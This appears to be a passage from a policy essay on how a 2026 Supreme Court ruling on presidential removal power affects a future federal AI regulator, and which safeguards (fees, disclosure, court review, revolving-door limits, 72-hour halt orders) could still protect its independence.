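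The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concludes that presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the Supreme Court's ruling would disrupt agencies such as the SEC, which Congress created to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Federal Reserve, the central bank, may be an exception. On the same day, the court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, one of its governors, could stay in her job while her case continued (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

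The majority's reasoning resembles the argument from public mandate, because under both, people with public power should answer to someone the public elected. But Congress is elected too, and it had chosen to keep some decisions away from the president. Voters also can't easily punish a president for one decision about one AI model.

A new federal AI regulator that wrote rules and imposed fines would almost certainly fall under *Slaughter*. So would the SEC if it supervised an AI version of FINRA. The court did not decide how far the ruling applies to offices without executive power, so Congress might still be able to protect members of a body that only tests models and recommends standards from removal. The ruling does not affect state regulators because it concerns the president.

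### Which safeguards still work

Legislators can protect a regulator's judgement in several other ways.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fees that companies must pay by law | Companies or politicians starving the regulator of money | The regulator may treat the companies as its customers |
| Fixed terms | Dismissal over an unwelcome decision | Largely unavailable for federal regulators since *Slaughter* |
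| Published criteria | Favouritism and arbitrary decisions | Companies may do only what the criteria require |
| Written reasons | Hidden motives | Officials can write reasons that conceal the real one |
| Appeal to a court | Unlawful or baseless orders | Delay, and judges who lack technical knowledge |
| Limits on moving between regulator and industry | Leniency towards a future employer | Fewer experts willing to take the job |

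The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. Unlike a customer who hires an auditor, these companies can't withhold the money after a bad inspection. If AI companies paid 0.1% of their turnover, the company with a turnover of €20 billion would contribute €20 million a year, roughly double what Congress allowed the testing centre in 2024. The rate should be permanent, or at least hard to renegotiate. The FDA's drug fees come up for renewal every five years, and the agency discusses its targets with the industry each time, which gives companies a chance to ask for faster reviews.

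Barring officials for one or two years from joining a company whose models they have examined would address the problem found among patent examiners. A lifetime ban on working in the industry would discourage most of the specialists a regulator needs. The shorter ban would also take less extra pay to offset.

A regulator can publish the level of danger at which it will stop a model, and the steps it follows, while keeping its test questions secret. It can also publish a short explanation of each decision and give the developer a fuller one in confidence. Requiring these disclosures protects the regulator's decisions even if a president can replace its head, because the new head has to apply the same law and explain any departure from it.

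**Courts.** An appeal is useful only if a judge has criteria to apply and can act in time. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required the censor to justify a ban and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Lawyers disagree about whether releasing an AI model counts as protected speech, but the procedure is sensible either way. American export-control law gives companies much less protection, because most decisions made under it are exempt from the usual court review of agency action.

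ARI proposes a procedure that would let officials act quickly without giving them unlimited discretion. Named senior officials could order a developer to halt training, internal use or release, effective immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force during an expedited case, but would end if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. The court would require substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent, and either side could appeal.

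In June, officials kept Mythos 5 offline for about two weeks before allowing a limited return. Under ARI's procedure, they could have stopped it just as fast, but by the fourth day they would have had to ask a judge for more time or let the order lapse.
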